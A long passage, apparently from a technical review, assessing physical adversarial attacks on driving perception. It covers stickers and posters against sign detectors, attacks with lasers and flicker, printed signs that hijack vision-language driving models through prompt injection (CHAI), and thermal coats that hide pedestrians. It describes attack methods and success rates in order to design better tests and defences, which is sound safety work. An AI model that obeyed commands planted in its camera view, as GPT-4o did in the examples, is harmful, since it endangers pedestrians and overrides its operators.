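Researchers soon designed attacks specifically for detectors. The RP2 team found their original stickers too weak to fool detectors and adapted the method. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) presents posters and stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector at varying distances and viewpoints. It also introduces an appearing attack, in which inconspicuous stickers make a detector report a stop sign that does not exist. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen and colleagues applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. The attack targets the labels that this detector gives to its proposed regions, and in physical tests the detector consistently labelled the altered stop signs as other objects, according to Gupta and Passerone. Chen and colleagues expected people to notice the conspicuous patterns, and perhaps guess their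 purpose, but still recognise a stop sign.

So Lu's group was right that fooling a detector takes a large, visible change, but wrong to suspect that it might be impossible. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives two reasons for the size of the change: the camera has to pick up the pattern, and any addition stands out on a sign's plain surface. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still reports the older claim that adversarial road signs are "currently not dangerous" to detectors, although it also covers successful attacks on Faster R-CNN. That claim holds for the original RP2 signs, but it is about eight years out of date for detectors in general.

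### From pixel patterns to generated pictures

Like RP2, two later attacks on detectors adjust the pattern pixel by pixel. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced SIB, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTE. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested SIB as an appearing attack. Ma's team pasted a pattern supplied by Zhao's team into 1,000 scenes without stop signs. YOLO v3, the model the pattern was designed on, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of the scenes, while seven other detectors did so in 0.5% to 20.4%. When Ma's team filmed the printed pattern outdoors, it worked on YOLO v3 only up to about 15 metres.

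Ma's team also tried to reproduce FTE but gave up on measuring its success rate, because Jia and colleagues had not published their settings for expectation over transformation. Without the range of sizes and angles, nobody can tell which views the attack should work from. Ma's team was promoting a rival method, so the comparison needs independent confirmation, but a biased choice of scenes would not easily explain such a wide gap between YOLO v3 and the other detectors.

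DiffSign creates images for appearing attacks using a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image that matches a written description. DiffSign adjusts the model's starting inputs, rather than individual pixels, until the detector YOLO v5 reports the chosen sign. A second term in the loss keeps the image close to the description and free of giveaways such as the word "STOP". The results look like street art or advertisements, for example an octagon with a ghost on it.

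For the physical test, Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from 0 to 30 metres at several angles. The camera had the same specifications as those in Baidu's Apollo driving system, but these recordings did not involve a car's own software. The widely quoted success rate of 83.3% is the share of video frames in which YOLO v5 reported the false sign. It averages over very different conditions:

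| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The false stop sign failed in more than half of the night-time frames, mostly at longer distances. The team tested other detectors only in sunshine and from straight ahead. The attack succeeded in 64% of frames on YOLO v4, 81% on YOLO v11 and 100% on Faster R-CNN. For YOLO v4, the rate fell from 100% within 10 metres to 17% between 25 and 30 metres. Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars past their posters, and the cars' displays showed the false sign in 97% of passes.

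The team says it is unclear why these pictures transfer so much better than pixel patterns, but one of their experiments offers a clue. They generated images resembling stop signs, each with one feature missing, and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. When the word "STOP" was missing, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, while people recognised one in 19%. When the octagonal shape was missing, the detector's rate dropped to 62%. The detector seems to rely more on outline and colour, while people rely on the word. This may explain the transfer, because several detectors could rely on the same large features, which also remain visible from a distance. AdvRoad, an attack described by Gupta and Passerone, fits this explanation because its posters imitate the road surface and make several detectors report obstacles that do not exist. Driving models that read text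 are a different kind of target, with their own attacks.

The posters are more noticeable than the term "street art" suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign image for a real stop sign, and an attacker would want that share to be low. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so most people found it odd.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack that hides its pattern on the sign itself. The patch is a thin ring along the sign's edge that covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or symbol alone. The researchers attacked four classifiers trained on Chinese signs, and in digital tests the highest success rates per image were between 80% and 92%. For the physical test, they printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles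 of up to 15°, taking 18 photographs of each type of sign. The attack fooled the classifier they designed it on in 78.3% of photographs and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%, and it succeeded less often at greater distances.

Ji and colleagues describe their method as viable against autonomous driving systems, but their test can't support that claim. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks as large as a 75-centimetre sign at about 5 metres. The study used no vehicle or detector, and the team cropped the photographs before classifying them. The search averaged over changes in size of only 10% either way, whereas a sign grows sixfold in the image as a car drives from 30 metres to 5. The narrow range was enough because cropping and resizing had already brought every sign to the same size, an effect Lu's group pointed out in 2017.

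### Attacks made with light

Light can appear just when a particular car approaches, and it can exploit properties of the camera that ink on paper can't reach.

The false signs that Israeli researchers projected onto trees, mentioned above, come from *Phantom of the ADAS* by Nassi and colleagues (2020). A projected speed limit looks like a speed limit to people too, so the attack needs no optimisation or knowledge of the model. It works because a detector classifies a sign by its appearance, and a single frame from one camera is not enough to establish that the shape on the tree is a physical sign. These "split-second phantom attacks" avoid notice by being brief, so a tester should vary how long the image stays visible and record the shortest exposure that produces a detection.

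Daylight limits every projector, because a projector can only add light to a surface. Ma and colleagues measured about 18,000 lux (the unit of illumination) on a sunny day and 80 lux at night. A projector that adds 500 lux would make the parts it lights less than 3% brighter than the rest of the surface in the sun, but about seven times as bright at night. Projection also needs a suitable surface and a clear line to it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* covers Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, a technique that projects an optimised pattern onto a real object and has the same limits.

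In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues (2024) bounced an infrared laser off traffic signs. The laser's light lies just beyond visible red and has a much shorter wavelength than the heat radiation that thermal cameras record. People can't see this light, but ordinary image sensors respond to it, so the camera may record bright marks on a sign that looks normal to the driver. A filter that blocks infrared well keeps the marks from reaching the sensor, but some cameras are built without one to gain sensitivity at night. The attacker must also keep the beam on the sign, and sunlight weakens the marks because it contains infrared too.

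GhostStripe, the flickering-lamp attack by Guo and colleagues (2024) described in the first section, exploits the camera's row-by-row exposure. If the lamp changes colour ten times while the camera exposes the rows, the image contains ten coloured bands. According to Gupta and Passerone, its designers report that it consistently fools sign recognition.

This is harder from a distance because the sign covers fewer rows of the image. In an image of 1,000 rows, each of the ten bands is 100 rows high. With the camera from the earlier example, a sign at 5 metres is 150 rows high, so one and a half bands cross it. At 30 metres it is 25 rows high and will usually have a single even tint. Faster flicker would make the bands narrower, but each row collects light for a short time, and changes within that time blur together. In the dark, when the lamp would otherwise be most effective, cameras expose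 each row for longer, which blurs the bands more. The bands also drift from frame to frame unless the lamp is synchronised with the camera, and a tracker that waits for several frames to agree may then ignore their effect. A camera that exposes all rows at the same time records no bands.

Some attacks use existing light. In their survey, Gupta and Passerone describe retroreflective patches by Tsuruoka and colleagues, which reflect a car's headlight beams back towards it and cause misreadings at night. The patches are inconspicuous by day, so a daylight inspection or test drive would not reveal them. The survey also covers work by Zhong and colleagues on shadows across signs, which trees and lamp posts can cast without any attacker.

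An attacker can also put the pattern on the camera lens. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* mentions a translucent patch, which its designers tested on a Tesla Model X. Unlike a sticker on a sign, a patch on the lens keeps the same size and position in every frame, so changes in distance, which defeat most printed patterns, affect only how the sign appears behind it.

Ji and colleagues consider attacks with projectors and lasers hard to repeat on a large scale because of the equipment's cost and the ambient light conditions they require. This is a reason to test printed patterns first, but light attacks are still worth testing, especially on a camera that has no infrared filter or exposes its image row by row.

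### What a sign test must vary and record

Testers first have to decide how far from the sign to start. A car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop gently (at 3 metres per second squared) and about 12 metres to stop hard (at 8). To keep the car from stopping at a stop sign, a hiding attack has to work from the point where braking should begin until it is too late to stop. RP2's laboratory photographs ended at 12 metres and the edge patches' at the equivalent of about 5, so neither set covers the distances that matter most at this speed. An appearing attack can work over a shorter stretch, since a few detections anywhere on the approach may be enough to trigger a reaction. DiffSign's range of 30 metres is adequate for town traffic but not for a motorway.

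Digital tests can screen candidate stickers before anyone prints them. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) argues that printing errors and camera noise weaken real stickers, so a model's accuracy under digital stickers is a lower bound on its accuracy under physical ones. The results from Lu's group support this, since all three of their patterns worked digitally but only one worked well on the road. However, the bound holds only for the attack tested, and a better attack could reduce accuracy further. It also does not cover lasers or flicker, because a pattern pasted into a stored image bypasses the sensor.

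On the test track, these conditions matter:

| Condition | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | From the start of braking until the car passes the sign | Results per distance band, and the sign's width in pixels |
| Angle | Sign ahead, to the side and on a bend | Angle and position of the sign |
| Speed | The range of speeds on roads with such signs | Speed, and number of frames per pass |
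| Light | Sun, cloud, dusk and night, with headlights on and off | Lux at the sign, direction of the sun, duration of any projection |
| Background | Sky, trees, buildings | A photograph of each site |
| Pattern | Full-size prints on more than one material | Size, material, and the views that the designer averaged over |
| Camera | The car's own camera with its usual settings | Resolution, exposure method, infrared filter |
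| Model | The complete detector on uncropped frames | Version, confidence threshold, and what the designer knew about it |
| Control | An unaltered sign, or for appearing attacks an ordinary poster, at the same spot | Results in the same form as for the attack |

Testing every combination of conditions would take thousands of drives. A more practical test varies one condition at a time and then combines the settings in which the attack worked best, since an attacker can also choose the place and time.

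The number of passes limits what a good result can prove. If an attack fails in all of ten passes, its true success rate per pass could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that upper bound below 10%. Extra frames from the same drive hardly help, because they share the same print, background and light.

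## Testing driving models that read text on signs

The attacks in the previous section make a detector pick the wrong label from a fixed list. Some newer driving systems instead use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds with text or actions. Such a model can read any words the camera records and may act on them, so an attacker can try showing it a board with a plainly written command.

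### How words in the scene become an order

A conventional planner receives only a sign's class, not the words on it. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested one such planner with the classes deleted but the sign plates left in the scene as anonymous objects. Compliance with the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9% over 580 paired episodes. A board that reads "turn left" belongs to no class, so this kind of planner would at most steer around it.

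A vision-language model works differently. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write it as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here I is the camera image and p is the prompt, the written question or order from the operator. The vision encoder f_v turns the image into vectors, and f_t does the same for the prompt. The language model f_l then produces the answer y from both. Because image and prompt share one numerical space, the model can answer questions about a picture, but words in the picture can also affect the answer much as words in the prompt do. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a model follows text it comes across while working as if the operator had written it. Chatbots that read web pages have the same weakness.

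A car can't ignore all written words, because some are legitimate instructions. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a sign that reads "turn right". It may direct traffic around a roadblock, point to a car park or lead the car off a cliff, and the image alone can't prove who put it there. A model that follows the wrong sign may have read every word correctly but failed to judge whether the sign was legitimate, so a test that only checks detections will miss the error.

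### Which cars use such models

The Chinese carmaker XPENG, for example, rolled out a "vision-language-action" model, VLA 2.0, in March 2026, according to the company's *AI Transforms the World* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September.

This model controls the car. The Chinese news report *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (凤凰网, 2026) describes it as driver assistance that links perception, decisions and vehicle control, so a person still has to supervise it. XPENG has been testing it in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July 2026 and plans the first global deliveries for the first half of 2027. XPENG's robotaxi is based on the same model.

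XPENG (2026) says that VLA 2.0 skips the "language translation" step and generates driving commands directly from what the cameras see. The CHAI attack targets models that first put their decision into words, but a model without that step might still have learned to associate written words with manoeuvres. Only a test on that model can show whether it has. Other carmakers' designs may differ, so a tester should ask whether the model produces a decision in words, and whether its output controls the car directly or goes to a conventional planner that can reject it.

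### How CHAI chooses the words and the colours

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". The team behind it, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, assumed an attacker who can put up a readable sign, knows the prompt and can query the model, but can't see its weights.

The attack has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short commands. The attacker's software pastes each one into several images in plain, high-contrast colours, checks whether the target model gives the desired answer, and returns the scores to the language model so it can propose better phrases. The team limited the list to ten phrases. In the second stage, a search tries random combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the best and concentrates on similar ones. The general method also covers font, size and position, but the team left these out to save queries.

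Choosing the phrase and optimising the sign's colours both contributed to the attack's success. In the driving test, signs telling GPT-4o to proceed succeeded in 58% of images with optimised colours and a random phrase from the list, 66% with the chosen phrases in plain colours, and 84% with the full method. In one example, the model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", then drove on when the team changed only the sign's colours. The researchers don't yet know why appearance has this effect, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

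The search rewards signs that work in many images, for the same reason that sticker designers average over many views. In a test with drones choosing a rooftop to land on, signs designed for a single image succeeded in 84% of the images they were made for but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many images succeeded in 73% of the images it was made for and 71% of new ones.

### What happened in the driving tests

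The main test used DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about images from six cameras to arrive at an action such as "brake" or "turn left". Burbano and colleagues ran it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B. They digitally added the signs to street photographs from the public nuScenes dataset, and counted an attempt as a success if the model output the action that the attacker wanted.

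They also printed signs for a small robotic car that used the same two models. A second robot stood in the car's way, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs were meant to make the car proceed. The rates for this test appear to be calculated per photograph from the car's camera, not per drive.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images, no sign | 2.1% | 33.1% |
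| DriveLM, images used to design the sign | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| DriveLM, new images with the sign | 81.9% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, no sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The rows without a sign show how often the model chose the attacker's action anyway. InternVL did so in a third of the new DriveLM images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the reported spreads of the rates with and without the sign overlap. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. The attack's lower success rate against InternVL is not evidence that InternVL would drive more safely, because it was wrong far more often than GPT-4o without any attack.

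SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes a separate text for each image, had a 56% success rate with GPT-4o on the images used for design. So the optimisation helps, but an attack can work on more than half of these images without it.

### When the model recognises the pedestrians and still goes

In one DriveLM scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to brake, citing the traffic signal and a possible collision with pedestrians or vehicles. With a sign ordering a left turn, it chose to turn left, although people were still crossing there. Its answers to DriveLM's other questions still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and signals, so the attack changed the model's decision without removing the pedestrians from its output, as a hiding attack would have done.

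GPT-4o's explanation also changed to state that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn, so an investigator who read only that sentence might never look for a sign. In the robotic car, the explanation mentioned the sign and stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as a suggestion that it was safe to proceed.

In the team's published example, GPT-4o recommended stopping when it saw a real stop sign alone, but turning left when the CHAI sign was also present. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also produced left turns. These are individual examples without success rates, so they don't show how often attacks in other languages work.

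### How far the results carry over to a car on the road

UC Santa Cruz's announcement reports "81.8% success on driverless cars". The figure comes from still photographs and a general-purpose model not trained for driving. The study did not test any production cars, and both models date from 2024. The attacker also knew the prompt, which a carmaker might keep secret.

A wrong answer about one set of photographs may have a larger or smaller effect during a drive. *ICR-Drive* (2026) notes that the effects of a misread instruction can build up over a route, while *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that other modules in a driving system can change an attack's outcome. CHAI's only closed-loop simulation, in which each decision affected what the camera saw next, involved a drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

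Later studies of other tasks found lower success rates. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, placed printed notes in view of a camera above a robot arm's workspace and asked three models where the arm should put a piece of fruit. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The researchers composed the twenty notes themselves and did not optimise their appearance, which may explain much of the difference from CHAI. The 5,670 queries used only 63 different photographs, so the percentages are less certain than the number of queries suggests.

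Another explanation, from Chang and colleagues, is that CHAI asked DriveLM an open question about what the car should do, so the sign did not contradict an instruction. In their own tests, which covered image editing and household tasks, the user had already given an instruction, and most models largely ignored simple text in the picture. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A car that behaved this way would ignore false instructions on signs, but it would also drive past a "road closed" sign.

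The robot arm results give reason to doubt that a standing instruction, such as a route to follow, would protect a car. The notes succeeded more often when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule than when it was simple, in 31.8% of queries against 19.2% for GPT-4o and 41.2% against 21.3% for Gemini.

### Defences that separate signs from orders

The simplest defence is to blank out all text in the image before the model processes it. This stopped every attack on the robot arm, but a car has to read road signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that reads temporary speed limits and electronic message boards at roadworks. Blanking out text would prevent it from reading either. Even without a filter, the system recognised only 54% of 39 speed limit signs, and four of the seven message boards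 it passed were blurred or incomplete in the image.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried two defences that leave the text visible. A prompt warning the model to disregard written instructions in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification step was 85% to 100% effective. If the model takes the warning literally and disregards road signs, the warning has the same drawback as the filter.

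Chang and colleagues split the work into three steps. One call to the model lists all text and symbols in the image, a second judges whether they are helpful or misleading, and a third makes the plan. They tested this on a GPT-4o image-editing agent with a text designed to override the user:

| Defence | Misleading texts followed | Helpful texts followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 53.3% |
| Filter for all instructions in the image | 0% | 0% |
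| Read, judge, then plan | 0.7% | 86.0% |

Chang and colleagues report only two driving examples, too few to estimate a success rate on the road. Their system ignored a billboard that said "turn right" and stopped at a "road closed" sign, while the unprotected model got both wrong. The system's three calls also take time, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in each extra second. The judging step also reads the attacker's words, and texts falsely reporting the task as finished remained a threat once the first step had copied them out. Chang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that fooling both steps is harder than fooling one, but a tester still needs an adaptive attack, redesigned to get past the judge.

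Another idea is to authenticate signs. UC Santa Cruz says the CHAI group will explore this, although the group doubts in its paper that it can work on public streets, where nobody can list everyone entitled to direct drivers. When Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues presented *CHAI* (2026) at a conference, they added that not all signs are static. For example, a construction worker may hold up a handwritten board that the car should obey.

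### What to vary in a test

Before testing any attack, the tester should check that the system obeys ordinary signs. If a car already ignores stop signs, its failure to stop during an attack isn't evidence that the attack worked. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports that SimLingo was the only driving agent in a simulator collection to stop and continue correctly at stop signs.

Each attack needs a control in which the sign carries harmless text. Burbano and colleagues removed the sign for their comparison on the robotic car, so their figures can't separate the effect of the attacker's order from that of a new object with writing on it. Suppose a car stops correctly in 96 of 100 trials with no board, 95 with a blank one, 88 with a board advertising a bakery and 30 with the attacker's order. The order then accounts for 58 of the lost stops, and the presence of any writing accounts for another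 7.

The measured effect also depends on the control. *GridDriver* (2026) gave a driving model the sentence "Road ahead is free" as a text input, not on a sign. Across 386 cases where the road was blocked, the sentence lengthened the planned three-second path by an average of 0.55 metres in one comparison and 0.21 metres in the other. The two controls were no text and neutral text of the same length. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models identify where photographs were taken, has a more complete set of controls: the original text, no text, similar text, random text and misleading text.

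The wording should range from direct orders to statements that only imply one, such as a claim that the road is clear. It should include claims of authority and orders forbidding the correct action, because the notes that transferred to all three of the robot arm's models used one or the other. The signs should be in the languages of the countries where the car will be sold and in at least one language that most local people can't read, since bystanders are less likely to report a sign they can't read.

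Testers should try each phrase in several colour schemes, because CHAI's "Proceed" sign failed in one and worked in another. Letter size matters too, as Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) emphasise in *Reading Between the Pixels*. With the camera from the earlier examples, letters 20 centimetres high span 10 pixels at 20 metres and 5 at 40, and fewer if the software shrinks the image before the model receives it. As with stickers, adding the text to images digitally is good enough for a first screening. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 models in which synthetic text had much the same effect as real handwriting.

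The tester should try the board on the vehicle ahead, at the roadside and next to a genuine sign that contradicts it. The robotic car tests don't support a general rule about placement, because the sign worked better beside the path against GPT-4o and on the obstacle against InternVL.

The test record should contain the model's chosen action, explanation and response time. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that makes a robot's model reason for longer instead of changing its decision. Such a delay matters in driving because a car that decides to brake a second too late may still hit a pedestrian it has recognised.

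## Testing thermal pedestrian detection

Stickers, posters and written boards rely on ink, which a thermal camera hardly records because it images heat. The black print on a T-shirt, for example, is about as warm as the white cloth around it. To hide from a thermal pedestrian detector, a person has to change how warm their body looks. A thick winter coat also does this by accident, so testers have to examine deliberate attacks and accidental concealment together.

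### What the camera records instead of colour

Every surface radiates heat, and it also reflects some of the heat that reaches it from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the power leaving each square metre is

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, the fraction of the ideal heat radiation at its temperature that it gives off. T and Tₛ are the temperatures of the surface and its surroundings in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The camera records only the sum, so a warm surface that reflects cool surroundings can look the same as a cool surface.

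Suppose a jacket is at 303 K (30 °C) and everything around it is at 283 K (10 °C). An ideal radiator emits 478 watts per square metre at the first temperature and 364 at the second.

- **Cloth, ε = 0.95:** 0.95 × 478 + 0.05 × 364 = 472 W/m², which looks like about 302 K.
- **Foil, ε = 0.1:** 0.1 × 478 + 0.9 × 364 = 375 W/m², which looks like about 285 K.

The foil is as warm as the cloth but nearly blends into the background in the image. The calculation includes radiation at all wavelengths, but the camera records only a limited band, so its readings would differ somewhat.

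The apparent temperature of foil also depends on what it reflects. If the same foil reflected a clear night sky that radiated like a surface at 253 K, it would appear to be at 259 K, colder than anything else in the scene. A test in a heated hall can therefore give a different result from one on a road.

Insulation lowers the surface temperature T instead of the emissivity. Heat flows from the skin through the clothing and then into the air, and the outer surface settles at

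T = T_air + (T_skin − T_air) × R_air / (R_clothing + R_air)

where each R is a resistance to heat flow. Take skin at 33 °C, air at 10 °C and a typical R_air of 0.1 m²K/W. A thin jacket with a resistance of 0.08 then has an outer surface at about 23 °C, and a thick winter coat with a resistance of 0.4 has one at about 15 °C.

Ink can still affect a thermal image in sunshine, because dark colours absorb more light and warm up. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, CDUPatch, which uses printed colours chosen for their effect on both the thermal and visible images. The thermal effect should fade after sunset, when a car most needs its thermal camera.

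### Adding heat and blocking it

The first physical attacks on thermal pedestrian detectors added heat. In 2021 Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University misled the detector YOLOv3 with a board of small light bulbs, but people could easily notice the board. In 2022 Zhu's group instead made clothing that blocked heat, using insulating material in a pattern like a QR code. The clothing worked from several angles, but it looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes both methods as effective but very complex to carry out.

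Later designs were simpler. The HotCold Block (2023) uses wearable warming and cooling pastes, which need no power supply. Also in 2023, Wei, Yu and Huang optimised the shape and position of insulating patches and reported success in more than 90% of images. Zhu's group applied thermal patterns to cars in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), so testers may need to check thermal vehicle detection too.

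In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a panel of small elements that they could heat or cool individually, so that one device could show many patterns. Heat leaks between neighbouring elements and blurs the pattern, so the team added a penalty for large temperature differences between neighbours. They also added a penalty for power use. With both penalties, the panel could produce the pattern, but the digital success rate fell from 59.6% to 48.2% of images.

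In the main physical test, a volunteer held the panel two metres from the camera, and YOLOv5 missed the volunteer in 96.1% of frames. At five metres the miss rate fell to about 42%, which the team attributed to the camera's low resolution of 160 by 120 pixels. The team also tested angles of up to 30° to either side.

For comparison, a second volunteer held nothing. Any board at room temperature hides part of a warm chest, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the board. The digital tests had a better control, a panel with random temperatures, which succeeded in 29.6% of images. On those figures, about three fifths of the effect came from having a panel at all.

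Li's team also compared several methods digitally, with nobody wearing or holding anything. On the selected test images, average precision was 1.00 without an attack, 0.87 with the random panel, 0.84 with the bulbs, 0.64 with the QR-code clothing, 0.54 with the warm and cool blocks and 0.41 with AdvDisplay. In this test, the optimised bulbs lowered precision barely more than the random panel did. The team was promoting its own method.

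### One pattern for every pedestrian

In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (March 2026), Hu, Guo and colleagues searched for a single arrangement of cold patches that would work on anybody. The pattern consists of blocks on a grid. The search selects which blocks to include and how far each edge curves in or out, within limits that keep neighbouring blocks apart. Heat spreads through materials and thermal cameras have few pixels, so fine detail would blur and the shapes are kept large and smooth.

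The search minimises

L(θ) = (1 / NK) × the sum, over all images i and distortions k, of φ(Γₖ(xᵢ(θ)))

where θ describes the blocks, xᵢ(θ) is one of N thermal images of pedestrians with the pattern added, Γₖ is one of K random distortions, and φ is the detector's confidence that it sees the pedestrian. Some distortions imitate folds in clothing, and others change the pattern's size and position or add sensor noise. This is expectation over transformation again, averaged over many people as well as many views.

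The attacker needs to know φ but not the model's weights. The software uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a set of random patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards both its own best version so far and the best pattern in the whole set.

For the physical test, the team put cold patches inside a transparent raincoat and photographed the wearer outdoors with a camera on a tripod, at seven distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every photograph taken from up to 6 metres away and in 85.29% of those taken from 8.4 metres. The reported overall success rate is 92.59%, although the rates at the seven distances average about 95%. The paper does not report the viewing angles or the number of wearers. Because the search also used YOLOv3, the test does not show whether the attack works on other detectors.

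The missing control matters more. The team reports no photographs of a person in the raincoat alone or with plain patches, and a plastic raincoat can change the heat image by itself. Some of the digital tests on YOLOv3 hint at how much the exact pattern contributes:

| Version of the pattern | Success rate per image |
|---|---|
| Full method | 62.42% |
| Best pattern from a purely random search | 55.41% |
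| Blocks with straight edges | 52.23% |
| Blocks as bright as the hottest parts of the image | 51.59% |
| Blocks with more complicated curves | 39.16% to 46.85% |

A random search came within 7 percentage points of the full method, and even hot blocks worked in half of the images. Much of the effect seems to come from covering part of the body with something of a different brightness, though a bad choice of shape can lower the success rate by 20 points or more. None of these versions is a true plain-patch control, because the software still searched for the best arrangement.

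The physical success rate was also far higher than the digital one, 92.59% against 62.42%. With traffic signs, digital tests tend to overstate what a printed pattern can do, so they make a useful first screen. This result suggests that testers can't assume the same for thermal patches. The short distances and the raincoat may explain the higher physical rate.

The attack's success depended heavily on the detector. When the team designed a separate pattern for each of nine detectors, the digital success rate on the same street images ranged from 20.20% for DETR to 89.91% for Faster R-CNN. DETR is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image, so it may depend less on the outline of the torso. The pattern designed on YOLOv3 worked against DETR in 14.30% of images and against YOLOF, another one-pass detector, in 63.29%.

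Hu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image YOLOv3 responded to. The response centred on the torso but became weak and spread out when the patches were added. They conclude that the patches break up the continuous warm shape that the detector uses to recognise a person. The maps fit this explanation but can't prove it, since any attack that hides a person from the detector would weaken the response.

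### A coat that works from every side

A patch on the chest has little effect when the camera sees its wearer from the side. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore designed a coat in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026). They built a three-dimensional computer model of a clothed person and covered it with real thermal photographs, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. Software then moved and turned dark squares on the model to lower the detector's confidence from all directions. The real coat looks ordinary to people because its insulating squares are on the inside, but the squares show up in a thermal image because the fabric over them stays cooler.

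Eight volunteers took part in the study. For the main test, volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera. The same people wore ordinary clothing, a coat with randomly placed insulating squares and the optimised coat, and the team sampled 6,000 frames from 100 videos. The white-box target, YOLOv9, missed these shares of them:

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
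| Random squares | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Optimised squares | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random coat is the best control among the thermal-only studies because it contains the same material as the optimised one. Randomly placed insulation added 15 to 19 percentage points to the miss rate, and optimising its position added about another 54. In the study by Li and colleagues, however, most of the digital effect came from the panel itself. Because the pattern's contribution varies between methods, every test needs a plain-material control.

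At 5 metres, the optimised coat succeeded in more than 77% of frames at every angle tested. It kept working in fog (74.58%) and after five hours of wear (77.83%). When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the success rate dropped from 81.06% to 60.79%, because their arms covered the pattern on the chest. Air temperatures above about 30 °C also weaken the attack, since the squares are then almost as warm as the body.

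The coat worked less well against detectors it wasn't designed on. The team designed it on YOLOv9 and then ran other detectors on the recordings. Reported attack success rates included 18.55% for DINO, a transformer, and 50.11% for YOLOv8. A second coat, designed on three detectors, raised these to 57.29% and 68.33%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses would therefore do better to design on several models.

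### How close the pedestrian has to be

All three teams trained their pedestrian detectors on street images from the thermal camera maker FLIR rather than on surveillance footage, which makes the results more relevant to cars. Hu and colleagues also tested on LLVIP, a dataset from cameras that look down on streets. Their digital success rate against YOLOv3 was 45.45% on LLVIP, compared with 62.42% on the FLIR images.

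However, Hu's and Li's teams removed every pedestrian less than 120 pixels tall. FLIR recorded the images for Hu's dataset using a 13-millimetre lens and a camera with pixels 0.017 millimetres wide, which gives a focal length of about 765 pixels. A person 1.75 metres tall is therefore 120 pixels tall at about 11 metres (765 × 1.75 / 120). This means Hu's team trained its detector almost entirely on people less than 12 metres away, the distance a car needs for a hard stop from 50 km/h. At 32 metres, where gentle braking would have to begin, the same person is only 42 pixels tall.

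The physical tests have the same limitation:

| Study | Detector | Distance | Angles | People | Plain-material control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 1 to 5 m | up to 30° either side | one with the panel | none |
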